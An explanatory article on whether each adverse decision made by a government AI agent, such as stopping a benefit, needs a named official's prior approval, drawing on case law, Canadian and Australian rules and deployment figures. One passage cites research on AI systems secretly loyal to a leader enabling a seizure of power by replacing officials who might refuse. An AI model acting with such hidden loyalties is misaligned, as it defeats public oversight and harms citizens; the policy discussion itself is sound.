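# Human authorization of individual decisions by government AI agents

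## Approving a system and approving each decision

Some laws on automated government require human authorization of individual decisions, meaning that an identified official or judge must approve a decision about a person before it takes effect, even if software did all the preceding work. Other laws let a public body approve the software once. A department tests the system, a senior official signs it off, and the system then handles every case. The choice matters most for decisions that can hurt people, such as refusing a visa or stopping a benefit. It has become more pressing as governments move from software that scores cases to AI agents that can act on them.

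An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can act in other systems, for example by stopping a payment or sending a notice. In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) similarly defined agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools to reach specific goals. That definition appears in *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis of a bill on the subject by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The OECD reserves "agentic AI" for several agents working together over longer periods, but governments tend to use "AI agent" and "agentic AI" interchangeably.

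A consequential decision is a decision by a public body that changes a person's rights, money, legal status or liberty. An adverse decision is a consequential decision that goes against the person. Granting and refusing a pension are both consequential decisions, and the refusal is also adverse. Most of the argument over human authorization concerns adverse decisions, since few people object when a machine correctly approves their payment.

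### One claim under both rules

Suppose a woman receives a monthly housing benefit. An AI agent at the benefits agency compares her declared earnings with payroll records from the tax authority and finds that her employer reported more than she did. It finds no letter in her file that might explain the gap, so it drafts a notice and proposes to stop the payment. She may have hidden income, or her employer may have booked three months of back pay in one month, or the payroll record may belong to someone else with the same name.

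Deployment approval is a single approval that lets a public body use a system on many cases without further permission. If the law requires only this approval, an AI agent can stop a claimant's payment without anyone authorizing that decision. Whoever approved the system looked at test results, perhaps a year earlier, and judged the error rate acceptable, but nobody has considered whether this claimant's case is one of the errors.

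Per-case authorization is permission that an identified person gives for one decision about one person before that decision takes effect. The authorizing official is the person who gives this permission and answers for it afterwards. In the housing case, the agent's proposal waits until the official has looked at the payroll entry and the file and has said yes or no. The agency also needs a deployment approval to run the agent at all.

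An official can sensibly approve a system that is wrong one time in twenty, but not an individual stop that they know is wrong. Deployment approval also tends to skip the question of whether AI should make the decision in the first place. Diane Hoffmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland, points out in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies* that US federal impact assessments start from the assumption that the agency will deploy the system. They cover data quality, costs and civil rights, but not that earlier question.

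### The range of rules

Legislators have more than two options. The list below runs from the loosest rule to the strictest, using the same housing claim.

1. No human involvement. The agent stops the payment and sends the notice by itself. German administrative law permits fully automatic decisions, but only where the authority has no discretion, as Ferrari Zumbini explains in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies* (2026). Discretion is legal room to choose between outcomes in the light of a person's circumstances.
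2. Human review on appeal. The payment stops, and an official opens the file only if the claimant objects. She has to work out what went wrong and write in, while short of money.
3. Checks on a sample. Officials pick some of the agent's stops, at random or by risk, and look at those. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, describe older benefit systems in Florida, Texas and California along these lines: caseworkers often reviewed sample outputs before the results became final.
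4. A final decision by an official. The agent proposes, and the payment continues until an official has decided to stop it.
5. Prior permission from a judge or independent body. The agency has to persuade someone outside its own ranks, as European Union law demands before police use live face recognition in public places. It would be a heavy requirement for a housing benefit.

Per-case authorization starts with the official's final decision. Where the law requires only a right of appeal or a review of samples, most stops take effect before anyone has looked at them. The usual legal term for such decisions, made without meaningful human involvement, is "solely automated decisions".

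Courts sometimes require a human role even when they accept the use of software. Under a 2015 Italian law, an algorithm assigned teachers to schools. It sent some highly ranked teachers far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues got their first choice. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, did not object to algorithms as such. But according to Ferrari Zumbini, it annulled the assignments in 2019 because the authorities had not published the software's criteria and there had been no meaningful human supervision during or after the process. If that summary is exact, a human check afterwards might have satisfied the court. The ruling is therefore rather weak authority for requiring a human to approve each assignment in advance, though it is good authority for requiring human involvement at some stage.

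### What agents change

Rystrøm and colleagues sort government AI into five classes, ranging from rules that programmers write by hand, through several kinds of trained model, to agents. A typical trained model only produces an output. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for instance, a statistical model scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and staff decide what to do. An agent can also take the next steps itself, such as fetching the records, weighing them, reaching a decision and sending the notice.

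On this account, oversight has to happen while the system runs, because the agent has already acted on the output by the time anyone evaluates it. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign, because the result comes out of a long process without the single moment of decision that per-case authorization, in effect, tries to restore.

For the people affected, the bigger change is how many of them a government can act against. Stopping a benefit over undeclared income used to take an investigator all or a good part of a working day, because they had to pull the payroll record, call the employer and write to the claimant. An agency with 500 investigators could open only so many cases, so it had some reason to pick the strong ones. This limit protected people, though no legislator designed it to. With an AI agent, the number of cases depends on the government's computing budget.

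Agents differ from older rule-based software in degree. Rule-based software could already do harm on a large scale. In 2023 US states used it to recheck who was still eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Programming errors, bad data and poor oversight led to hundreds of thousands of improper removals, according to Hoffmann. But such software could not read a letter from a landlord or make sense of an odd payslip, so files of that sort went to a person by default. Agents can handle at least some of these files, so those no longer have to go to a person.

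Rystrøm and colleagues find no evaluation that accurately measures what AI agents can do on administrative tasks, and they add that agents' abilities are so uneven that their failures are hard to predict. They also expect that if citizens use their own agents to file claims, agencies will receive more claims and be even more tempted to let software decide them.

### Government use in 2026

The best figures come from the United States, though they cover all AI, not only agents. On 14 April 2026 the White House budget office published an inventory of 3,611 AI uses at 56 federal agencies. About half of them, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 105 percent, while Brookings' *Assessing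 the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 percent. The two figures differ because the official 2024 total was 1,757, while Brookings' percentages imply a total of about 2,130.

Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. The budget office requires agencies to report on testing, monitoring and appeals for those uses. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of this information. The agencies may have done the tests without writing them up, but a deployment approval is less reliable when the records supporting it are incomplete, as the public records are.

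True agents are rarer. StateScoop's *State governments are starting to pursue agentic AI* reports that in early 2026 the association of US state chief information officers knew of eight states that used them, with a lot of human oversight. The association's Amy Glasscock expected early uses to be small, low-risk tasks. Kansas has gone further with automation. Its labor department rebuilt its whole system, and software now adjudicates some claims while staff handle those that need judgment, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026).

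The clearest deployment of an agent at national scale is in Diia, the Ukrainian government's public-services app and website. An assistant on the website began issuing income certificates in September 2025. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026) reports that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used it and had obtained just over 6,000 certificates, so most of them presumably came with questions. On 14 May 2026 the government added the agent to the mobile app. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) lists three functions, which are residence certificates for adults, residence certificates for children, and traffic fines. The agent produces a certificate within minutes of a request in ordinary language. For fines, it sends the driver a notice and a payment link. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's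 Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) reports that the ministry counted 3 million users in the first month.

None of these functions is an adverse decision. The agent tells drivers about fines that already exist, and the drivers pay them themselves. Diia therefore shows that a government can let an agent act unaided for millions of people, but it doesn't show what happens when an agent makes adverse decisions.

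The United Arab Emirates plans to go much further, with a framework that mandates agentic AI in half of government sectors, services and operations by 2028. The government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) describes systems that "make decisions and carry out authorised tasks". The plan includes agents that run workflows without human intervention, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI to take over half of UAE public sector*. Presight, an Abu Dhabi vendor, told The National (2026) that it already processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government, though a "decision" could be anything from routing a form to refusing a permit.

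Officials disagree about whether people can stay involved at such volumes. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts, as Will reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026). Rojas was talking about IT and security work, and wanted agents to have minimal privileges, so his remark may not apply to benefit decisions. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection favored keeping humans in the loop. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which decides benefits, has promised that AI will not replace its human claims processors. Some of its staff say the tools they use produce incorrect information, according to a member of Congress whom Robles cites in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (2026).

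### Whether any statute names agents

Most of the laws that govern these decisions predate AI agents and don't use the term. The European laws that Ferrari Zumbini compares concern algorithms, automatic administrative acts or AI in general. *Government Use of AI*, WashU Law's list of US state laws, includes titles such as Connecticut's act on AI and automated decision-making. Forkast (2026), a trade outlet, reports that no country had enacted a comprehensive statute on AI agents, which does not rule out narrower ones.

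California's statutes already define "artificial intelligence" and "generative artificial intelligence", and the bill SB 1106 would add a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence". The state Senate passed the bill 39 to 0, and by 1 July 2026 it was before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's analysis called the bill's definition "neither simple nor broad" and proposed a replacement. The committee also wanted the state's technology department to assess the use of agents in its yearly inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. Nothing in the bill would require anyone to authorize what an agent does to a particular person.

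A law can cover agents without naming them, however. A statute on automated decisions covers an agent that makes one, and some rules are broad by design. The Canadian directive, for example, applies to everything from fixed rules to generative AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The California analysis supports this kind of drafting because a definition lasts longer if it describes what a system does rather than how it does it. With agents, the word "decision" is more likely to cause difficulty. An agent may open an inquiry, demand documents and hold back a payment "pending review", and the claimant can run out of money well before anyone makes what a lawyer would call a decision.

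### An invented benefits agency

A hypothetical agency reviews 1,000,000 claims a year from people who already receive a benefit. Its AI agent leaves 800,000 of them alone and proposes to stop payment on the other 200,000. Of those proposals, 190,000 are correct and 5 percent are wrong, so 10,000 people would lose money that the law entitles them to if the agency carried them all out. The example ignores any mistakes among the 800,000 payments that continue, because those cost the agency and not the claimant.

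These numbers are hypothetical, but the set-up is plausible. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that analyzes cases in SNAP, the US food-aid program, and flags possible problems. States also have a new reason to look for errors, because most of those with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay up to 15 percent of the benefits themselves. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent, but it includes underpayments as well as overpayments, so it doesn't show how often an agent's proposed stops would be wrong.

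With no human involvement, all 10,000 people in the example lose their payments. A right of appeal helps those who use it. Under per-case authorization, officials have to open 200,000 files a year, and the agent's decision is correct in nineteen out of every twenty.

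## The case for and against requiring a person for each decision

People who want officials to open all 200,000 files appeal to legal authority, fair hearings, accountability and the limits on state power. Some of these arguments support only a human role somewhere in the process, rather than an official's approval of every decision.

### Legal authority

Statutes usually give a power to an office-holder, such as a minister or a tax commissioner, and often leave that person some discretion. If a commissioner may waive interest on a late tax bill where that is "fair and reasonable", someone has to consider whether a waiver is fair and reasonable for the particular taxpayer. An AI agent that decides alone uses a power that the legislature gave to the office-holder.

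Requiring ministers to make personally every decision the law assigns to them would rule out most human government, as well as the use of AI agents, because no minister can read every file. The English Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), after an official at the Ministry of Works requisitioned Carltona's factory under wartime regulations. The company objected that the regulations gave the power to the minister, who could not pass it on. The court held that civil servants act in their minister's name, so in law the official's decision was the minister's own. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, added that the minister still had to answer to Parliament for the decision, and would have to answer for giving an important matter to someone too junior.

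Both sides can cite *Carltona*. It has been settled since 1943 that the decision-maker named in the statute may know nothing about the case, which makes it harder to object when software does the work. But in *Carltona* an official had considered whether to take the factory, so the court had no reason to address decisions that no person had considered.

An Australian court came closer to addressing that question in 2018. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest for late payment, and he asked the office to waive the interest. The officer handling the request typed details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the letter before it went out. In it, the office agreed to accept A$839,115, interest included, by the end of January 2015. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The office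 then told him that the letter was a mistake, and later waived only a small part of the interest.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. There had therefore been no decision, and the office was free to make one that differed from the letter. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

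Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since departments already used software for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether outsiders would see the letter as a decision. Otherwise, he argued, an agency could disown anything it sent out by pointing to what its staff were thinking. The majority accepted that the result might look unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare, because officials and software now depend so much on each other. Some legal scholars, for instance in *Deliberation and automation*, have also argued for a flexible, modern reading of the word "decision".

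*Pintarich* is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants protection from decisions made by machines, because the taxpayer lost. The same reasoning might let an agency take back a grant that its AI agent had issued. The precedent is also narrow, because the majority called their test a general statement that might not suit every issue. An officer had dealt with Pintarich throughout, so they did not have to rule on a decision that software made by itself.

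Legislatures can settle the matter with a deeming provision, a clause under which the law treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official or agency. Kerr cited an example from Australia's business names legislation of 2011. By 2024 Australian statutes contained 46 provisions that let a computer make administrative decisions, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission to a Senate committee from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney.

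The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) explains to Australian departments how such deeming clauses work. A statute must expressly authorize a system to make decisions under it. It must also nominate, by position or title, the person who bears ultimate responsibility, usually the minister or agency head. If the decision involves discretion, the department should first take advice from the Attorney-General's Department. A deeming clause therefore supplies legal authority and a responsible person, but does not require that person to have seen the case.

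A recent Australian bill goes a long way in this direction. It concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which paid for the support of 774,456 people in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). As the government introduced it in May, the bill allowed the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme to have a computer program pay or reject claims and approve some support plans, and it allowed the minister to add other kinds of decision later. Brennan and colleagues point out that the power extended to decisions that involve discretion, an evaluative judgment or the forming of a "state of mind". They know of no earlier Australian statute that expressly allowed this. The bill addresses nearly every point made by the *Pintarich* majority, since Parliament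 can apparently provide by statute for the mental process that the majority found missing.

The bill also let the chief executive replace a computer's decision with a better one, but barred the chief executive from delegating that power. Brennan and colleagues read this to mean that ordinary staff could not correct the program's mistakes. They also feared that the clause would restrict internal review, because the chief executive cannot review their own decisions.

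The bill is now in force as the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026), according to the Federal Register of Legislation. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (2026) describes an amendment that requires the chief executive to publish details of certain automation arrangements at least seven days before they start. The department's list of later Senate amendments includes nothing on automation, so the power to automate discretion probably survived.

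Some Australian politicians want general rules instead of one clause per statute. Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, a private member's bill, would create a mandatory framework for the whole federal government. The framework would include human oversight and review rights, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has assigned its Attorney-General to develop its own framework.

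Other countries have also been relaxed about legal authority. *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards* (della Cananea, 2026), a comparative study, finds no country with a fundamental objection to automated decisions. Germany and Italy passed short rules to put the validity of such decisions beyond doubt, and Spanish law defines automated administrative action as action taken without any employee. Lawyers in some countries speak of a "human reserve", a claim that a person must oversee an automated decision at least at the end. Della Cananea treats it as an argument a claimant can make in court rather than a settled rule.

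The argument from legal authority is therefore strong against an agency that automates decisions without permission but weak once a legislature has granted it. Even with a deeming provision, the concern about discretion remains. Brennan and colleagues give the example of a benefit for citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. Software can look up citizenship in a database, but assessing the risk of poverty requires a judgment about one household, and a legislature that asks for that judgment presumably wants a person to make it.

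Defenders of automation answer that an agency can exercise its discretion in advance. The designers decide how much weight savings, rent and illness should carry, and the system applies those weights to everyone. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, finds that administrations increasingly do this, and that it raises questions of legitimacy and democratic control. Agencies have always written internal guidelines, but administrative law has long required officials to remain willing to depart from them when a case calls for it. Weights fixed in advance can't account for a circumstance the designers never thought of. Even Brennan and colleagues would let software exercise discretion where the result clearly benefits the person, so their argument supports per-case authorization mainly for adverse decisions that involve discretion.

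### A fair hearing

American lawyers usually start from *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for livestock dealers in Kansas City, under a statute that required a "full hearing". The dealers alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", and the Supreme Court sent the case back so that the dealers could try to prove their allegation. Applied to AI agents, the ruling seems to mean that if the law requires a hearing, the official who stops a payment has to consider the evidence about that payment.

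When the case returned to the Supreme Court, the Court applied the rule less strictly than its wording suggested. Hughes had already accepted that subordinates could collect, sift and analyze the evidence. By 1938 the Court knew that the Secretary had sampled a record of more than 10,000 pages to get the gist, read the dealers' briefs and talked to his staff. The Court considered that sufficient, but it struck down the order because the dealers had never had a proper chance to learn and answer the government's case. In 1941 it added that the dealers' lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary about his thinking at all. An official who spends a minute reading an AI agent's summary could claim to have given the matter about as much consideration, in proportion, as the Secretary did.

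Another difficulty is that per-case authorization only requires an official to look at the case, whereas a hearing gives the claimant a chance to speak. The employer of the woman with the housing benefit, for example, may have booked three months of back pay in one month. If nobody has asked her about it, the official won't find that explanation in the file. A letter giving her four weeks to explain might protect her better than an official's signature.

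Under Australia's new disability law, the agency must tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a response, and then explain its decision before it recovers the money, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). But a person or a program still has to read the response, and software that misread a payroll record may also misread the participant's explanation. Notice and per-case authorization work best together. If a legislature can adopt only one, the right to hear the accusation and answer it is probably the better choice for people who are able to reply.

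How much procedure the US Constitution requires depends on a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his federal disability benefit after a state agency reviewed his questionnaire and medical reports. The agency had sent him its tentative view and invited a written reply, but he had no oral hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court held that he was not entitled to one. A court has to weigh three things:

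- the person's interest in what the government is taking away;
- the risk of a wrong result under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The error rate was as hard to determine in 1976 as it is now. Reviewers had overturned 3.3 percent or 58.6 percent of the agency's decisions, depending on which decisions were counted. The Court also reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare, because a recipient who loses it may have nothing to live on. Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Mathews*, replied that creditors had taken the Eldridge family's home and furniture. A housing benefit that depends on income is closer to the welfare in *Goldberg*.

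Applying the test to the invented agency takes a few more invented numbers. Suppose the benefit is $900 a month, and a claimant whose benefit is wrongly stopped waits six months for an appeal to restore it. She goes without $5,400 and may lose her apartment. Suppose also that each review takes half an hour and costs $25 in staff time, so 200,000 reviews cost $5 million. Payments continue while files wait for an official, so in the 190,000 cases where the proposal is correct, the agency keeps paying people who no longer qualify. Each extra week of waiting across those cases costs about $39 million.

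The safeguard's value depends on the catch rate, the share of a system's wrong recommendations that officials correct. The table gives the agency's cost for each wrongful stop that its officials prevent.

| Catch rate | Wrongful stops prevented | Staff cost for each | Extra payments for each, one-week wait | Extra payments for each, one-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5,000 | $1,000 | $7,900 | $1,100 |
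| 10 percent | 1,000 | $5,000 | $39,500 | $5,600 |

If officials catch half the errors within a day, the agency spends about $2,100 for each person it saves from going six months without $5,400, which easily justifies the safeguard. If they catch a tenth of the errors after a week's wait, it spends about $44,500, and a court could reasonably prefer a faster appeal. Most of the cost comes from the wait rather than the officials' salaries, and the agency can try to recover the extra payments. Judges don't do sums like these, and an eviction has no agreed price, but whether per-case authorization is justified under the test depends on how quickly officials decide and how many errors they catch.

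### Someone who answers for the decision

If an official named in the file stopped a claimant's payment, the claimant's lawyer, a manager or a court can ask that official why. The agency can retrain or dismiss an official who keeps making mistakes, but nobody can discipline an AI agent. An official who expects questions also has a motive to check the case properly before signing and to write down the reasons for the decision, which the law may require anyway.

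In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how this can go wrong. She argues that the human nearest a highly automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, protecting the system much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators thought a valve had closed because a light had gone out, but the light indicated only the electrical command to the valve, not its actual position. Much of the blame still went to the operators.

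The same thing could happen in a benefits office. Suppose an official approves stopping benefits in 150 cases a day, working from one-page summaries. One summary leaves out the employer's letter, the official signs, and a family loses its home. At the inquiry, the department produces the signature. The record shows only the official's mistake, even though the department chose the summaries and set the daily target.

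Australia already has an official role with this defect, according to Brennan and colleagues. Since 2024, the government has used a computer tool to set funding for older people's care, and human assessors must accept the result. The disability agency announced a similar design, in which staff would interview the person but could not change the plan the tool generates. They could only request a new assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson told journalists that this was not an automated system, because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that a human makes a system less automated only if they have real power over the outcome.

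Elish's argument is a serious objection to placing a person next to a machine and calling that oversight, but not to giving the person control. An official who has the full file, enough time and the power to refuse can fairly answer for approving a decision. If any of those is missing, the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the job. The law therefore has to hold the authorizing official accountable for the decision about the claimant, and the executive who approved the system accountable for its error rate, the quality of the summaries and the workload. Deeming provisions name only the executive, so nobody answers for the particular case. If the law requires only a signature, the blame may in practice never reach the executive.

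### A limit on state power

Governments have always needed many officials to act against large numbers of people. Officials write the letters, collect the fines and make the arrests, and some of them may refuse, delay or talk to a newspaper. If AI agents do this work, a government needs fewer officials.

Judges and lawmakers have dealt before with single approvals that cover many unnamed people. In 1763 an issue of *The North Briton* attacked the king's speech. To find out who had written and printed it, Lord Halifax, a British secretary of state, issued a general warrant, one that named no suspects, and his messengers arrested 49 people. English judges condemned such warrants over the next few years. Americans objected similarly to the writs that let British customs officers search wherever they liked, and the Fourth Amendment of 1791 requires a warrant to describe the particular place to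 search and the persons or things to seize.

Deployment approval resembles Halifax's warrant in that one signature covers people the signer has never considered. The comparison is of limited help, though, because the judges objected mainly to the messengers' freedom to search whomever they suspected, and the messengers were human. Conventional software with published criteria leaves less room for such discretion than a messenger had, while an AI agent that weighs evidence in ways nobody specified leaves more. The history supports requiring a separate authorization for each named person, given by someone other than the searcher, but it gives little support to the idea that human involvement is a protection in itself.

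Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the contemporary version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove that need by replacing the people who might refuse. They worry especially about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, openly or in secret. They are writing about seizures of power rather than the administration of benefits, but a government could do a lot to punish its opponents with tax penalties, canceled licenses and stopped payments well before anything looked like a coup.

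One objection is that a government will appoint people who sign whatever they are given. This would be easy if the law required only a signature. One loyal official, spending ten seconds on each, could approve all 200,000 of the invented agency's stops in about 14 weeks of full-time work. If the law required an official to spend half an hour on each file, the same stops would take 100,000 hours, or about 60 officials working for a year. A determined government can find 60 loyal people too, but it would have to hire them, and any one of them might keep copies of the files.

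In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, Archibald Cox. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that same evening. The two refusals didn't save Cox's job, but they made his dismissal a public scandal within hours, and the House of Representatives soon began to consider impeachment. Requiring a person's authorization can therefore help expose an abuse even when officials willing to sign keep the requirement from preventing it. But such exposure is not a reliable safeguard in a benefits office where each of 60 officials sees about 3,300 ordinary-looking files a year and may not notice that the stopped benefits are concentrated in opposition districts.

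An official's refusal can also harm the public. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licenses because same-sex couples had won the right to them. Requiring a person's approval only for adverse decisions largely avoids this problem, because an official's refusal to sign would leave a payment running rather than cut it off.

Davidson and colleagues also want developers to build AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. An AI agent might well refuse more reliably than a frightened official, because it has no livelihood to lose. But this works only if the government has not altered the agent, and their concern about secret loyalties is a reason not to rely on it alone. Requiring signatures from many officials adds a second, imperfect barrier that fails in different circumstances, though a legislature could repeal either one.

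### The case for approving the system

The best-known legal defense of automated decisions in the United States is *Regulating by Robot* (2017), by Cary Coglianese and David Lehr. They argue that machine learning can fit within existing administrative and constitutional law if agencies use it carefully. The Constitution lets Congress delegate a power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. A learning algorithm, they point out, needs its designers to state its goal with mathematical precision, which is more guidance than most officials get. Judges have also worried about delegating public power to private parties because those parties have interests of their own, which an algorithm does not have.

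They assess fair procedure with the same *Mathews* test and reach a favorable conclusion. An agency can measure an algorithm's errors on past cases before using it and compare them with its officials' errors. If the algorithm makes fewer, adding an official could make the procedure worse. Because human reasoning is not very transparent either, they also think an agency can usually satisfy the duty to explain itself by disclosing the algorithm's objective, data and test performance.

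Much of this is persuasive for the systems Coglianese and Lehr had in mind, which predicted a defined outcome from a table of data, but less so for the AI agents of 2026. An agency usually instructs an agent in ordinary language, so the delegation argument loses its best premise, that the system's goal is stated with mathematical precision. Errors are also harder to measure when the agent takes twenty steps and chooses which records to fetch. Their comparison between the algorithm and the official also omits the arrangement that most supporters of per-case authorization want, in which an official can block an adverse proposal but cannot create one. This can't produce more wrongful stops than the agent would alone, though it will prevent some correct ones.

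Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, objects to the emphasis on accuracy and argues that people accept a decision from the state when they can see who made the rules, follow the reasons and get a credible review. A system that is nearly always right can still seem arbitrary to the public. That may well be true, but Abiri's proposed remedies are published rulebooks, short letters with reasons and impartial review of contested decisions. An agency could provide all of these without having anyone authorize a decision in advance.

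Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, and colleagues make the most ambitious case against human approval in *The Agentic State* (2025). They expect AI agents to handle much of the routine work of public administration at any hour, faster than any office could, and to apply the same rules to everyone. Officials would set goals and limits in advance, watch the results and step in when something went wrong, rather than approve individual outputs. In their view, requiring a person to approve each step slows the service and adds little safety.

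Opponents of requiring a person for each decision have a strong point about consistency. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami had an 88 percent chance of success before one immigration judge and a 5 percent chance before another in the same building. Human judgment is therefore not a neutral standard. But consistency is dangerous when an agent is faulty, because it repeats the same mistake in every similar case until someone notices, whereas careless officials make different mistakes. Brennan and colleagues recount that the Australian tax office had to apologize after sending up to 200,000 automated letters about old debts without explaining how the debts had arisen.

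Speed matters most to people who are waiting. A family that needs a housing benefit gains a great deal if an agent grants it in ten minutes, but when the government wants to stop a benefit, the gain from speed goes mainly to the treasury. A rule requiring a person to authorize only adverse decisions would let the agent handle 800,000 of the invented agency's 1,000,000 claims at full speed.

Limits set in advance are the part of the proposal that competes most directly with per-case authorization. An agency could forbid its agent to stop any payment based on a single record, to stop more than 500 payments a day, or to change the benefits of people in hospital. Such limits are inexpensive and unaffected by fatigue, but they protect people only from dangers that somebody foresaw. Brennan and colleagues argue that a human is needed for the rest, because even sophisticated AI can rarely make a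 nuanced assessment of one person's circumstances. That claim is getting harder to defend, as current models can read a whole file and pick out an unusual fact. But it is unknown whether they do so reliably enough to stop someone's rent money, given the lack of evaluations that Rystrøm and colleagues noted.

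## Which decisions trigger the requirement

A law that requires human authorization needs a test for which decisions are serious enough, so that officials don't have to approve every library fine. Canada's federal government scores each automated system with a questionnaire. The test in German law is how much discretion the authority has, while in the European Union's data protection law it is how much the decision affects the person. American rules mostly describe or list the uses they cover. These tests can produce different results for the same decision, such as stopping a housing benefit, and an agency that dislikes the result can often find a way around it.

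### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers systems that departments have developed or bought since April 2020. Before using such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire and publish the results. The current version has 65 questions about risk, grouped into six areas, and 41 about what the department has done to reduce that risk, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

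| Area | What the questions cover | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, people the program serves | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and how reversible they are | 52 |
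| Data | Personal information, security classification, accuracy | 55 |
| Total | | 169 |

The department adds up its risk points and, separately, its points for reducing risk, which can total at most 75. If it has 60 or more points for reducing risk, it takes 15 percent off the risk score. It then calculates the resulting score as a percentage of 169 to find the level. Up to 25 percent is level I, up to 50 percent is level II, up to 75 percent is level III, and anything above that is level IV.

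In the version in force in 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision at impact levels III and IV, but let systems at levels I and II make decisions without direct human involvement. The directive also required approval to deploy a system, from the department's top civil servant at level III and from the Treasury Board at level IV.

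Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025. The government's *Progress on AI in government* describes the main changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The wording proposed in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) still required a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV, and added that people at those levels must review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide to the amended directive from a consultancy that sells help with the questionnaire, also says human intervention is mandatory from level III. According to the guide, departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line.

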